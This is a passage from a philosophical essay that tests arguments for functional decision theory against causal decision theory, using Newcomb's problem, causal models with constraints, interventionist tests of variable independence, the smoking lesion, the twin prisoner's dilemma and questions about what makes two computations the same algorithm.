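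Those hypotheticals don't always lead to bad advice, either. In another of their cases, a predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. CDT and FDT both say she should refuse, since paying wouldn't remove any termites. But if Carl has termites and imagines paying, he imagines that the letter would still have come, which would make the predictor wrong. His hypothetical has the same defect as in Damascus, but this time he makes the choice Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

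### Three kinds of impossibility

The argument against mismatched settings needs five premises or steps:

1. The simulation and the agent compute the same function on the same input.
2. A function has exactly one output for each input.
3. Both machines work correctly, so each physical output is the function's output.
4. Therefore S and A are equal.
5. An agent should not judge its options by scenarios in which S and A differ, because it knows they are equal whatever it chooses.

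The third and fifth are the doubtful ones. How much they can support depends on whether "impossible" means contrary to logic, to physics, or to the assumption that both copies work.

Logic supports the second premise because a decision function has one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 has one answer. But S and A are physical outputs, and a physical device can give a wrong answer without violating logic, as a calculator would if it displayed 7337 for this sum. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a cosmic ray could strike a calculator in just the right way to change its output, and they describe the outputs as logically constrained to agree only "insofar as the calculator made no errors".

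A mismatch is also physically possible, because a cosmic ray could change one copy's output without breaking any physical law. Nobody at the boxes needs to be able to produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that causal relations uncontroversially hold in cases where people have no practical way of manipulating the cause.

A defender of FDT could appeal to determinism. If the laws of nature and the state of the world before the choice allow only one act, any other act is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate a deterministic world for Death in Damascus. But every option the agent does not take is impossible in this sense, so an agent who refused to consider such options would have nothing to compare.

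Assuming that both copies work excludes every mismatched setting, but it also excludes one of the matched settings that FDT needs. For example, if the code is D = 1, which one-boxes, the assumption excludes the setting in which both copies two-box.

| Setting (S, A), with one-boxing code | Contradictory? | Against the laws of physics? | Machines that have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | no | no | none |
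| (1, 2) | no | no | the agent's |
| (2, 1) | no | no | the predictor's |
| (2, 2) | no | no | both |

FDT compares (1, 1) with (2, 2). Physically, (2, 2) is a bigger departure from normal operation than (1, 2). If each machine has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the wrong output, (1, 2) happens about once in a thousand cases and (2, 2) once in a million.

An agent who follows FDT imagines that both machines work and that the function itself returns 2. If the function actually returns 1, this premise contradicts logic, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is true in no possible world. Philosophers call reasoning from such a premise counterpossible reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of it as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, though they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians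 reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be a contradiction.

This reply has some force, because an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know which of the two outputs is impossible. But it also weakens the objection that CDT considers impossible scenarios. If the agent's code outputs one-boxing, CDT evaluates two-boxing by imagining that the machine is faulty, while FDT evaluates it by imagining that a false mathematical statement is true. A rule against impossible scenarios would exclude FDT's before CDT's, since machines can be faulty.

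### Adding a constraint to the causal model

A more careful argument for FDT would be that S = A is the kind of relation that no intervention should break. Some relations are of this kind, such as a total being the sum of its parts. But a standard causal model lets us set any variables to any values. If it includes low-density cholesterol, high-density cholesterol and their total, we can set them to 120, 70 and 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) addresses this by adding a set of permitted states to the model's variables and equations. A state is a solution only if it satisfies the equations and belongs to the permitted set.

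They illustrate the effect with two temperature scales. An equation sets the Celsius temperature to 35, and a vulnerable patient suffers heatstroke at 40 or above. The Fahrenheit temperature has no equation, because the constraint F = 1.8C + 32 already makes it 95. If we set it to 104, the model has no solution, since the Celsius equation still gives 35 and the constraint requires 40. We first have to *disconnect* the Celsius variable, which means deleting its equation so that only the constraint determines it. Setting Fahrenheit to 104 then makes Celsius 40, and the patient has heatstroke.

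We can treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. We keep the equations S = D and A = D, let the code be D = 1, and permit only states in which S = A.

| Model, with one-boxing code | Set A to 1 | Set A to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint S = A, all other equations kept | $1,000,000 | no solution |
| Constraint S = A, with S disconnected | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| No constraint | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

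If we keep the constraint and all the other equations, we can't set A to 2, because S = D still makes S equal to 1. When an intervention has no solution, every claim about its result is vacuously true. "The agent would get $1,001,000" and "the agent would get nothing" are then both true, so we can't use the model to choose an action. If we remove the equation S = D, the constraint makes S equal to 2, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. This gives FDT's comparison, while keeping S = D and dropping the constraint gives CDT's.

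This is the best formal statement of FDT's case. We intervene only on the agent's own output, and the simulation's output changes with it, although no causal arrow runs from one to the other. The model also keeps S and A as two variables. Unlike a list of allowed interventions, a constraint explains why the mismatched settings are excluded. They would break a non-causal relation, as setting one object's weight to both 70 kilograms and 300 pounds would.

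Beckers and colleagues note that one can read the interventions abstraction theory disallows as interventions with no solution. They add that a more systematic understanding of which interventions are meaningful would be useful. Their definition doesn't provide one, because it lets the modeller choose any set of states as the permitted set, for any reason.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows the danger. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Paris calculator had been green, the Tokyo one would still have been pink. Yet a modeller could write "same colour" as a constraint, disconnect the Tokyo calculator's colour from its causes, and conclude that painting the Paris calculator green would turn the Tokyo one green too.

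An equality also leaves open which variable should follow the other. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) considers the temperature of a room and the reading of a thermometer in it. The constraint that the two are equal doesn't determine which one causes the other, so the modeller has to decide this from background knowledge. If we disconnected the room's temperature from its other causes and set the thermometer to 25 degrees, the model would predict that the room warms to 25 degrees.

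### Which equation should give way?

Even when a constraint is undisputed, the result of an intervention can depend on what the modeller disconnects. Beckers and colleagues show this with a point on a plane that has both Cartesian and polar coordinates. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the origin, and we want to set its horizontal coordinate to 4. We can do this in three ways that all satisfy the geometry. Keeping its height moves it to (4, 4), keeping its angle moves it to about (4, 5.33), and keeping its distance from the origin moves it to (4, 3).

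Newcomb's problem offers a similar choice. Suppose D has its own equation, which fixes it at the value the programmer chose. We could disconnect D instead of S. Setting A to 2 then makes S equal to 2 through the constraint, and D equal to 2 through the equation S = D, so the agent has acquired different code. In the ordinary problem this also pays $1,000. But with the earlier $2,000,000 bonus for the longer, two-boxing program, disconnecting D pays $2,001,000, while disconnecting S still pays $1,000.

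We can also build a model that doesn't assume S = A at all. Let F be the value of the function, and let W_S and W_A record whether the predictor's machine and the agent's machine work. The constraints are now true by definition: a machine works if and only if its output equals F. The equations fix F at 1 and both machines as working, while S and A have no equations and get their values from the constraints. Setting A to 2 again has no solution, because a working machine cannot output 2 when the function's value is 1. There are two natural ways to restore consistency:

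- Disconnect W_A. The agent's machine fails, the simulation still outputs 1, and the agent gets $1,001,000.
- Disconnect F. The function's value becomes 2, both machines work, and the agent gets $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares express the same contrast using the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between a type, such as a word, and its tokens, such as the separate printings of that word. A CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type.

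Both sides accept the constraints in this model, so appealing to them can't settle the disagreement. The argument for disconnecting F is that a deliberating agent asks, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", not what would happen if a cosmic ray struck her. An act caused by a fault would hardly be her decision. The argument for disconnecting W_A is that machines, unlike theorems, do fail, and that an intervention normally overrides the causes of one variable without disturbing anything elsewhere. Both arguments are about what it means to consider an option, and they wouldn't change if everyone agreed that mismatched outputs can happen.

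### Are two outputs like two units of measurement?

*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) offers a useful test of whether S = A should count as a constraint. In its models, every constraint comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. In one example, supply equals demand even if someone sets either of them, but not if someone fixes the price. An ordinary causal equation stops holding when an intervention sets the variable it determines, whereas a *functional law* holds under every intervention. The paper's examples of functional laws include the ideal gas law, which ties the pressure of a gas in a fixed volume to its temperature, and changes of variables that describe the same system in different terms.

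S = A does not meet the test for a functional law. It holds only because both outputs follow the code, and a cosmic ray could flip one output without changing the other. By contrast, nothing could change a person's weight in pounds without changing her weight in kilograms.

Suppose a person steps onto a scale marked in pounds and then onto one marked in kilograms. Her weight in pounds and her weight in kilograms must agree because they are one quantity, but the two readings can disagree because either scale may be faulty. S and A correspond to the readings, and the value of the function corresponds to the weight. If the simulation malfunctions and prints 1, the predictor fills the box whatever the function's true value is, so the box's contents depend on the simulation's output. A defender of FDT can define both variables as "the function's value", which makes them necessarily equal, but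 then they no longer describe the event that fills the box.

S = A is not a law, but the distance between the two machines is not the reason. Quantum mechanics may provide an example of distant events that nobody can set separately. In experiments of the kind Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described, two particles with a shared origin show correlated results when measured far apart. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have argued that the usual rule linking causes and correlations does not apply here, because no available intervention would separate the two sides. Their reason is that the pair has a "non-separable" quantum state, which does not break down into a state for each particle. *Interventions and causality in quantum mechanics* argues instead that the rule can in principle apply.

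Even if Hausman and Woodward are right, the two copies of a program don't share a physical state of this kind. Each machine has its own memory, and a technician can change one without affecting the other.

### Woodward's test and its exemption

Philosophers of causation have a general test for whether variables are distinct enough to set separately, which James Woodward calls independent fixability in *Downward Causation and Levels*. A set of variables passes if interventions could produce every combination of each variable's possible values. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail the test, because nobody can do the second without the first.

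Woodward's sense of "possible" includes combinations of values that causal laws exclude. He counts the states of a particle at different times as independently fixable, even though the laws of motion exclude many combinations of earlier and later states. The simulation's earlier output (S) and the agent's later output (A) are similar. The code and the normal working of the machines exclude a mismatch between them, but logic, mathematics and the meanings of the words do not, so S and A are also independently fixable.

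Experiments can sometimes show independence directly. Woodward's example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on nerve cells. The voltage across a cell's membrane affects the channels that carry ions through it, and the currents in those channels affect the voltage. They used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level, whatever the channels were doing. An engineer could similarly force the agent's machine to output 2 and check the simulation's record, which wouldn't change.

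A defender of FDT might answer that S has to match A because S is stipulated to be the output of a perfect simulation. The description "a correct prediction of A" is logically tied to A, but the printout it describes is an event that could have been different. Woodward describes an old argument with a similar flaw. Some philosophers held that a desire to drink beer cannot cause someone to drink beer, because the two are logically connected. Most came to reject the argument, since a person can have the desire and not drink, or drink without the desire.

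The logical node F does worse on this test. If D is the text of the program and F is its output, then the combination D = 1 and F = 2 is mathematically impossible, so a model that contains both variables fails the test.

Woodward does relax his rules for some variables that cannot vary separately, including mental and physical properties, the case that matters most to philosophers. Many believe that mental properties *supervene* on physical ones, meaning that the mental can't change unless the physical does. Suppose a decision supervenes on a brain state, and an action follows. To test whether the decision causes the action, we would normally hold the action's other causes fixed, including the brain state. But then the decision can't change either, so it seems to have no effects of its own. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments make mistaken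 assumptions about what to hold fixed. He exempts a property's supervenience base, here the brain state, from the variables that an experimenter has to control. He does the same for variables related by definition, so a test of the effect of total cholesterol should not hold both of its components constant.

If S and A had an exemption like this, we could change the agent's output without holding the simulation's output fixed, and count the resulting change in the box as an effect of the agent's choice. One-boxing would then earn $999,000 more than two-boxing, which would support FDT. But Woodward's exemption covers variables that are related by supervenience or definition, and S and A are not, because the agent's output can change while everything about the simulation stays the same.

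The exemption is controversial even for minds and brains. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner accepts it for total cholesterol, which is just the sum of its parts and so can't have separate effects that might confound an experiment. He sees no such guarantee when the two properties are distinct and neither reduces to the other. The brain state might then cause the action by itself, while the decision changes alongside it but has no effect.

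The only experiment that could tell these possibilities apart would change the decision while holding the brain state fixed. Supervenience makes that experiment impossible, so every test anyone could run would give the same result for both causal structures. Under Woodward's revised theory, the decision nevertheless always counts as having an effect. Baumgartner concludes that the theory either begs the question against those who think mental properties have no effects or adopts a convention for drawing causal graphs. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) set out what they consider the strongest version of the case against mental causes and then propose a new way to overcome it.

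Baumgartner's objection is stronger for two machines, because neither machine's output is part of the other's or reduces to it. We can run the decisive experiment here too, by changing the agent's output, leaving the simulation alone, and seeing that the box doesn't change.

If it were impossible to set the two copies to different outputs, a defender of FDT could use Woodward's reply to Baumgartner that two causal graphs describe different structures only if some possible manipulation distinguishes them. A causal decision theorist could then no longer claim that the box depends on the simulation's output and not on the agent's. But the defender couldn't claim the opposite either, because by the same principle there would be no fact for the two sides to disagree about.

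## Does ruling out mismatches assume what functional decision theory has to prove?

Mismatched outputs are possible, so a modeller who leaves them out needs some other reason. A critic of FDT can say that the only people with such a reason are those who already accept FDT. The charge has four steps:

1. If only matched settings count, the merged variable has two values, which pay $1,000,000 and $1,000, so the agent should one-box.
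2. If mismatched settings count as well, two values are not enough, and setting the agent's output alone always favours two-boxing by $1,000.
3. The theory of abstraction takes the list of settings that count from the modeller.
4. An argument from the merged variable to one-boxing therefore gets its conclusion from the modeller's list, not from the theory of abstraction.

The first two steps are arithmetic, and people who work on abstraction openly accept the third. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* lets a modeller leave some low-level interventions without a high-level counterpart, and says that any further restriction on the translation must come from the context, not the definition. That is sensible for a theory with many uses, but here the context is Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which restrictions it requires.

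The obvious suggestion is to list whatever the agent can control. Everyone agrees that an agent at the boxes can output 1 or 2. If that means the agent controls only A, the list contains "set A to 1" and "set A to 2", and the merged model fails. If it means the agent controls what the algorithm outputs wherever it runs, the list contains only the matched settings, and the merged model passes.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says a causal decision theorist will insist that the contents of the opaque box are "entirely outside her control". Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of complaint that agents do have a say in what they output, and that the predictor responds only to that output. Both sides can therefore accept the instruction "list what the agent controls" but disagree about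 what belongs on the list.

### The same exclusion in the smoking lesion

If a perfect correlation were enough to rule out mismatches, FDT would give the wrong advice by its own standards. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose again that the lesion always causes both smoking and cancer, that neither occurs without it, and that smoking itself does no harm.

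This is Newcomb's problem with the names changed, as the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed. The lesion replaces the two-boxing code, cancer replaces the forecast of two-boxing, and smoking replaces taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case has the same structure once the termite letter has arrived, with every payoff $1,001,000 lower.

| Forecast, choice | Health, habit | Payoff in both | House, response to letter | Payoff |
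|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box, one-box | no cancer, refrain | $1,000,000 | no termites, pay | −$1,000 |
| one-box, two-box | no cancer, smoke | $1,001,000 | no termites, refuse | $0 |
| two-box, one-box | cancer, refrain | $0 | termites, pay | −$1,001,000 |
| two-box, two-box | cancer, smoke | $1,000 | termites, refuse | −$1,000,000 |

As before, merging cancer with smoking and allowing only the first and last rows favours refraining, as EDT advises. FDT recommends smoking, because the cancer does not depend on what the agent's decision function outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion.

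They recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion problem. In their formal version, the lesion changes what the agent wants, so she has to choose without knowing her own desires. They also point out that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters those agents from smoking would vanish.

These are fair complaints, but they don't apply to the termite letter, where the agent knows exactly what she wants and has accurate beliefs. Since the letter is true, only the first and last rows can occur. If only those rows count, she should pay, and lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. But according to both CDT and FDT, she should refuse.

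FDT's reason for excluding mismatched copies must therefore be one that doesn't apply to the lesion or the letter. A constraint like S = A isn't enough, because a modeller can write the same constraint for cancer and smoking.

### What an early commitment would change

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a reason. They consider a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One makes her take a single box and takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The other makes her refuse to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first, because it greatly improves her chance of getting the million, and decline the second, because it does nothing for her health. They conclude that the two dilemmas must differ in a way that matters to the decision.

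The next table shows how much an agent gains or loses if she would otherwise take both boxes, or if she has the lesion and would otherwise smoke. "Early" means before the predictor runs the code, or before the cancer starts.

| Change | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the agent early | forecast and choice both change: +$999,000 | only smoking changes: −$1,000 |
| Bind the agent at the last moment | only the choice changes: −$1,000 | only smoking changes: −$1,000 |
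| Change the common cause early | new code changes both: +$999,000 | removing the lesion changes both: +$999,000 |

The first row separates the two problems using only ordinary causation, so anyone can accept it, including a committed two-boxer. It also gives the right result for the termite letter. An agent who commits in advance to paying doesn't get rid of any termites, and she loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound.

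Two variables may share a cell only if they have a common cause that the agent's own deliberation settles. The third row shows why it isn't enough that some early intervention would change both variables. A surgeon who removed the lesion would change both smoking and cancer, but the agent can't remove it by thinking about whether to smoke. Thinking about the boxes, however, does seem to settle which kind of chooser the agent is.

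By the time the agent faces the boxes, the predictor has already copied its code, and that code is as fixed as any lesion. The agent's deliberation causes its own act but not the code or the simulation's earlier output. If "settles" means "causes", then the agent settles only A, and the second row of the table applies, where the two problems are alike.

A defender of FDT will say that deliberation instead settles what this decision function outputs, and that the simulation's output depends on the same fact. On this reading, the test sorts the cases as FDT requires. But dependence on what the function outputs is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by subjunctive dependence, and the defender still has to show that an agent should choose by that kind of dependence.

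Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap in their argument with the principle that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Causal decision theorists who reject this principle for the transparent boxes can reject it here too. CDT recommends that an agent change her way of deciding for future problems of this kind while continuing to two-box in any that are already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that a correct theory of rationality would advise people to stop using it. Their argument is worth taking seriously and doesn't presuppose FDT, but it is about what a theory of rationality should be like, and its strength doesn't depend on merging variables.

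The early commitment also justifies less than FDT requires. Schwarz describes an agent deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make his life miserable but would rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. According to Schwarz, FDT tells the son to have children, because if it recommended against them, his father would probably have had none. But the son can't commit early enough to affect his father's choice, because he did not exist when his father made it. The commitment test therefore puts the two choices in separate cells, while FDT, as Schwarz reads it, links them.

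The twin prisoner's dilemma is similar if the copying has already happened. If one twin then binds herself to cooperate, this has no effect on the other twin. FDT still recommends cooperating, so it must exclude mismatches because both twins compute the same function, not because an early commitment would have changed both of their acts.

### Can a causal decision theorist exclude mismatches?

Wolfgang Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that CDT recommends one-boxing once we draw its causal graphs properly. Spohn had been a self-described "ardent two-boxer" since 1976. If his argument works, it gives us a reason independent of FDT to treat the forecast and the act as varying together.

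He starts from the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the payment does not depend on whether you drink. Tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention tonight.

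Spohn answers by giving the decision its own node in the graph, separate from the act. If you really decide before midnight, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. You compare deciding to drink with deciding not to, and $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours. On his account, being decided includes refusing to reconsider the next day. All the arrows are ordinary causal arrows. If we leave the decision out of the graph, an arrow seems to run backwards in time from the drinking to the scan, but Spohn attributes this to their common cause, the decision.

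He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the agent's decision causing both the forecast and the act. His treatment of smoking shows how this differs from trusting correlations. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he says you should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he says you should not smoke, or even want to. Smoking and cancer could be perfectly correlated in both cases. The advice changes because in the second case the common cause is part of the agent's own decision-making.

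This gives the phrase "a cause that the agent's deliberation settles" a meaning that a causal decision theorist can accept, without using a logical node or impossible suppositions. But in the usual story, the agent hears about the boxes only after the forecast, so the decision seems to come too late to cause it. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and discovers this by deliberating. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

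Spohn's reason for ruling out mismatches is independent of FDT, but it covers only predictors who respond to a decision the agent has already made. With a simulating predictor, the commitment that causes the forecast is the agent's code, and an agent who discovers a commitment in its code has learned a fact rather than made a decision, much as a patient might discover a lesion. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither player's decision causes the other's, so no single decision causes both acts.

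### The fallacy of the twins

Game theorists made a version of the circularity charge long before FDT was named. They objected to the claim that two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma must cooperate because they are bound to choose alike. The economist Ken Binmore criticized this reasoning as the "fallacy of the twins" in *Playing Fair* (1994).

In a later essay, *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore traces the mistake to a question his mother asked when he misbehaved: what if everybody did that? He silently answered, "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his behaviour wasn't going to affect anyone else's, he could not see why it mattered what would happen if it did. He finds the same error in Spinoza, who argued that if reason recommended treachery to one man in danger, it would recommend it to all, and in Kant's rule to act only on maxims one could will as universal laws.

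The fallacy is to cross out the two mismatched outcomes of the four and then choose the one with the better payoff from the two that remain. A forum essay, *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses and defends this reasoning. According to the essay, if both players are highly rational and entirely selfish, and both know this about each other, then each knows that "I cooperate and the other player defects" can't happen. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is clearly better.

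This defence relies on the players' rationality to show that their choices match. But if rational players defect, both of these players will defect, and a player who imagines cooperating is imagining that she makes a mistake. Nothing in the story implies that the other player would make it too. To know that the other player would match her cooperation, she must already know that cooperating is rational, which the argument was meant to show.

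The essay then turns to an atom-by-atom replica, which is a harder case for Binmore. A replica copies mistakes as well as good reasoning, so the match no longer depends on what rationality recommends. FDT relies on this stronger kind of match. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if everything that computes her decision function gave a different output, not what would happen if everybody behaved as she does. She could agree with the young Binmore about most naughty behaviour, since the other children were not running his algorithm.

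Binmore's answer still applies to replicas if "affect" means "cause", because neither replica's choice causes the other's. But it contains no argument that only causal effects matter. Binmore himself allows that what everybody is doing is sometimes a very good reason to do the same.

The economist Peter Hammond (2008) defends the cooperators more modestly. He considers a game with many identical players, in which following the rule that is best for the group always leaves the individual worse off. Some players think "quasi-magically", which means they act as if their own behaviour affected the others' disposition to follow the rule, although they don't believe there is any causal link. Hammond calls this "rational folly" and finds that it can sustain cooperation, though this doesn't show that such players reason correctly. He also notes that standard game theory excludes them, so it too assumes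 in advance what players may hold fixed when they consider their options.

### Do merged agents form a coalition?

A more sympathetic way to justify the merged variable would be to treat the two copies as a coalition, which chooses for all its members. Perhaps sharing a variable just means acting as a coalition. This would help FDT, because game theory already has accounts of how coalitions choose.

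Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026), in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, come closest to this question. They turn a causal model into a strategic one, which shows what agents can do and when. Their first main result is that abstracting the causal model and then building the strategic one produces the same model as building the strategic one first and then abstracting it. Their second is that a causal dependency in the abstract model implies one in the detailed model. Neither result implies that agents whose variables share a cell form a coalition.

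Even if their second result applied to the merged variable, it would not favour one-boxing. The box depends on M in the merged model, so it must depend on something in the detailed model. Its dependence on S meets that requirement, so nothing follows about whether it depends on A.

*Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) summarises a framework with a related result about groups. In this framework, an agent's possible actions are interventions on that agent's variables. A group is a "but-for" cause of an outcome, one without which the outcome would not have happened, exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it. We can apply this to a full box by treating the simulation and the agent as two players. The agent had no strategy that would have left the box empty, but the simulation had one, and so did the two together.

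So the pair controls the box, as FDT's defenders would like. But a coalition can choose any combination of its members' actions, including S = 1 and A = 2, which pays $1,001,000. It should pick that combination if it serves the interests of the agent at the boxes. Treating the copies as partners therefore leads to the four-valued variable, not the two-valued one. To get the two-valued variable, we would need a coalition whose members can only act alike, and we would again have to justify leaving mismatches off the list of values.

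*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives a test for when a group can count as one agent, and the test allows members to differ. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their countries should pollute. Interventions, which might represent taxes or advocacy, change each citizen's preferences separately. A country counts as an agent to the extent that a model with one set of preferences per country predicts the results.

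With a voting method called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the high-level model's average error was 0.062, compared with 1.254 for a baseline that ignored the interventions. With median voting, the model's error was 0.142 and the baseline's was 1.248. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model's error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. A high-level model of a country can therefore pass or fail this test without anyone assuming that the citizens agree, whereas the two-valued variable for S and A passes only after the modeller has ruled out disagreement.

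### Does the two-boxer choose a list too?

Yudkowsky and Soares counter that the usual argument for two-boxing only restates CDT's way of comparing options and gives no independent support for it. According to that argument, two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. This comparison holds the forecast fixed while the act changes. In the language of abstraction, the two-boxer has a list with two entries, "set A to 1" and "set A to 2".

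They argue that every theory has its own version of dominance. If we hold fixed the relation between forecast and act, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off, so one-boxing dominates. If we compare options by what they are evidence for, refusing to smoke dominates smoking. They object similarly to the claim that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. That claim may explain why a theory with known faults does well in one case, but as an argument against a new theory it begs the question by assuming that one-boxing is irrational.

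FDT's proponents would rather judge theories by how much agents earn. They say FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz objects that "depends" can mean several things. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He thinks FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" is defined to suit it, so he sees no independent test that FDT wins.

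The same ambiguity affects how we compare the theories' results. Among agents who face accurate predictors, followers of FDT end up richer, because nearly all the outcomes are matched and FDT followers get the better matched outcome. But an agent who can see that the million is there gets $1,000 more by following CDT, and that comparison is between a matched outcome and a mismatched one. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average. He prefers to ask which theory gives the better result in a given situation, however it arose, and admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

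One commenter on Schwarz's post replies that the cases where CDT does better are logically impossible, since a perfect predictor would never have filled the box for a two-boxer. The commenter is again ruling out the mismatched settings. Schwarz answers that he meant predictors who are very reliable but can be wrong, so his cases are possible.

He also disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's account of what an agent using CDT has to imagine. They compare it to imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz suggests that an agent who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing. Her act and her function then agree, and if the box is empty, the predictor made a mistake. The prediction and her act still don't match in that case, but CDT can describe it without a contradiction.

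The counter-charge succeeds against anyone who offers dominance as a neutral proof of two-boxing. The two lists are not quite equivalent, though. CDT uses the same rule for the boxes, the lesion and the letter. FDT needs a different graph for the lesion than for the boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to work out such graphs from observation is "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

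One can also use the full list of four settings without committing to a decision theory. It records what the box and the payoff would be under each intervention. Followers of FDT accept those facts but deny that an agent should choose by considering the mismatched cases. A causal modeller can therefore reject the two-valued variable as a summary of how the money gets into the box and still have no view on how many boxes to take.

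## What makes two computations instances of the same algorithm?

FDT's defenders could answer the circularity charge with a test for whether two machines run the same algorithm, provided the test didn't refer to the choice they want the agent to make. The test would have to count a simulation of the agent as running the same algorithm, and exclude a gene that is merely correlated with the agent's choice.

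The argument for FDT depends heavily on two computations being the same algorithm. Soares and Levinstein hold that an agent who controls her own algorithm also controls her twin's, "because those are the same algorithm". *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 essay defending FDT, argues that one-boxing must be right once we assume that the predictor and the agent both depend on the agent's decision procedure. A two-boxer will want to know how to tell when that assumption is true.

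Two processes can give the same output on one input without running the same algorithm. A clerk who stamps "one-box" on every form computes nothing, yet his forecasts match every one-boxing agent. If the prizes changed so that the transparent box held $2,000,000, CDT, EDT and FDT would all recommend taking both boxes. A sensible agent and its simulation would both switch, while the clerk would go on stamping "one-box". A predictor who reads the agent's genes would also miss the switch, because changing the prizes doesn't change anyone's genes.

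Two-boxers can run this prize test too, and they will agree about the results. Turning the test into a general definition of "the same algorithm" is much harder.

### A calculator with the opposite sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If they use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in another notation. MacAskill thinks there is nothing here beyond the two physical processes and our interpretation of them. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then also be a matter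 of interpretation, and FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

The example is a weaker objection than it seems, because value maps can account for the relabelling. The two outputs in a cell need not use the same labels. Suppose the predictor's simulator prints 2 when the code one-boxes and 1 when the code two-boxes. The equation S = D becomes S = 3 − D. If she knows this, she fills the box when she reads 2. The modeller can then map the setting S = 2, A = 1 to M = 1, and the setting S = 1, A = 2 to M = 2. The payoffs for M = 1 and M = 2 are still $1,000,000 and $1,000.

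If the predictor doesn't know about the labels, she fills the box when she reads 1. One-boxing code now gets nothing and two-boxing code gets $1,001,000, so FDT recommends two-boxing. The advice changes because a different printout fills the box, which is a physical fact about the predictor and doesn't depend on how we read the printout. It also doesn't matter whether we say that the foreign calculator adds in another notation or that it adds and then reverses the sign, because its display depends on the sum either way.

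Unfortunately, the same freedom lets a gene count as an instance of the agent's algorithm. Suppose everyone with a certain gene two-boxes and everyone without it one-boxes. If we label the gene 2 and its absence 1, the label always equals the agent's output. Two value maps can show that things vary together, but not that either of them computes anything.

### When the map does the work

MacAskill also argues more generally that one physical process may run many algorithms at once, because most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and usually many mappings are available. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, an agent who followed FDT would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes.

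Research on neural networks suggests that such mappings are easy to come by. Sutter and colleagues base their theorem, that any network matches any algorithm under unrestricted re-encoding, on five assumptions. Roughly, they assume that:

- the possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one
- no layer of the network loses information about the input
- the network could still produce any output from any layer
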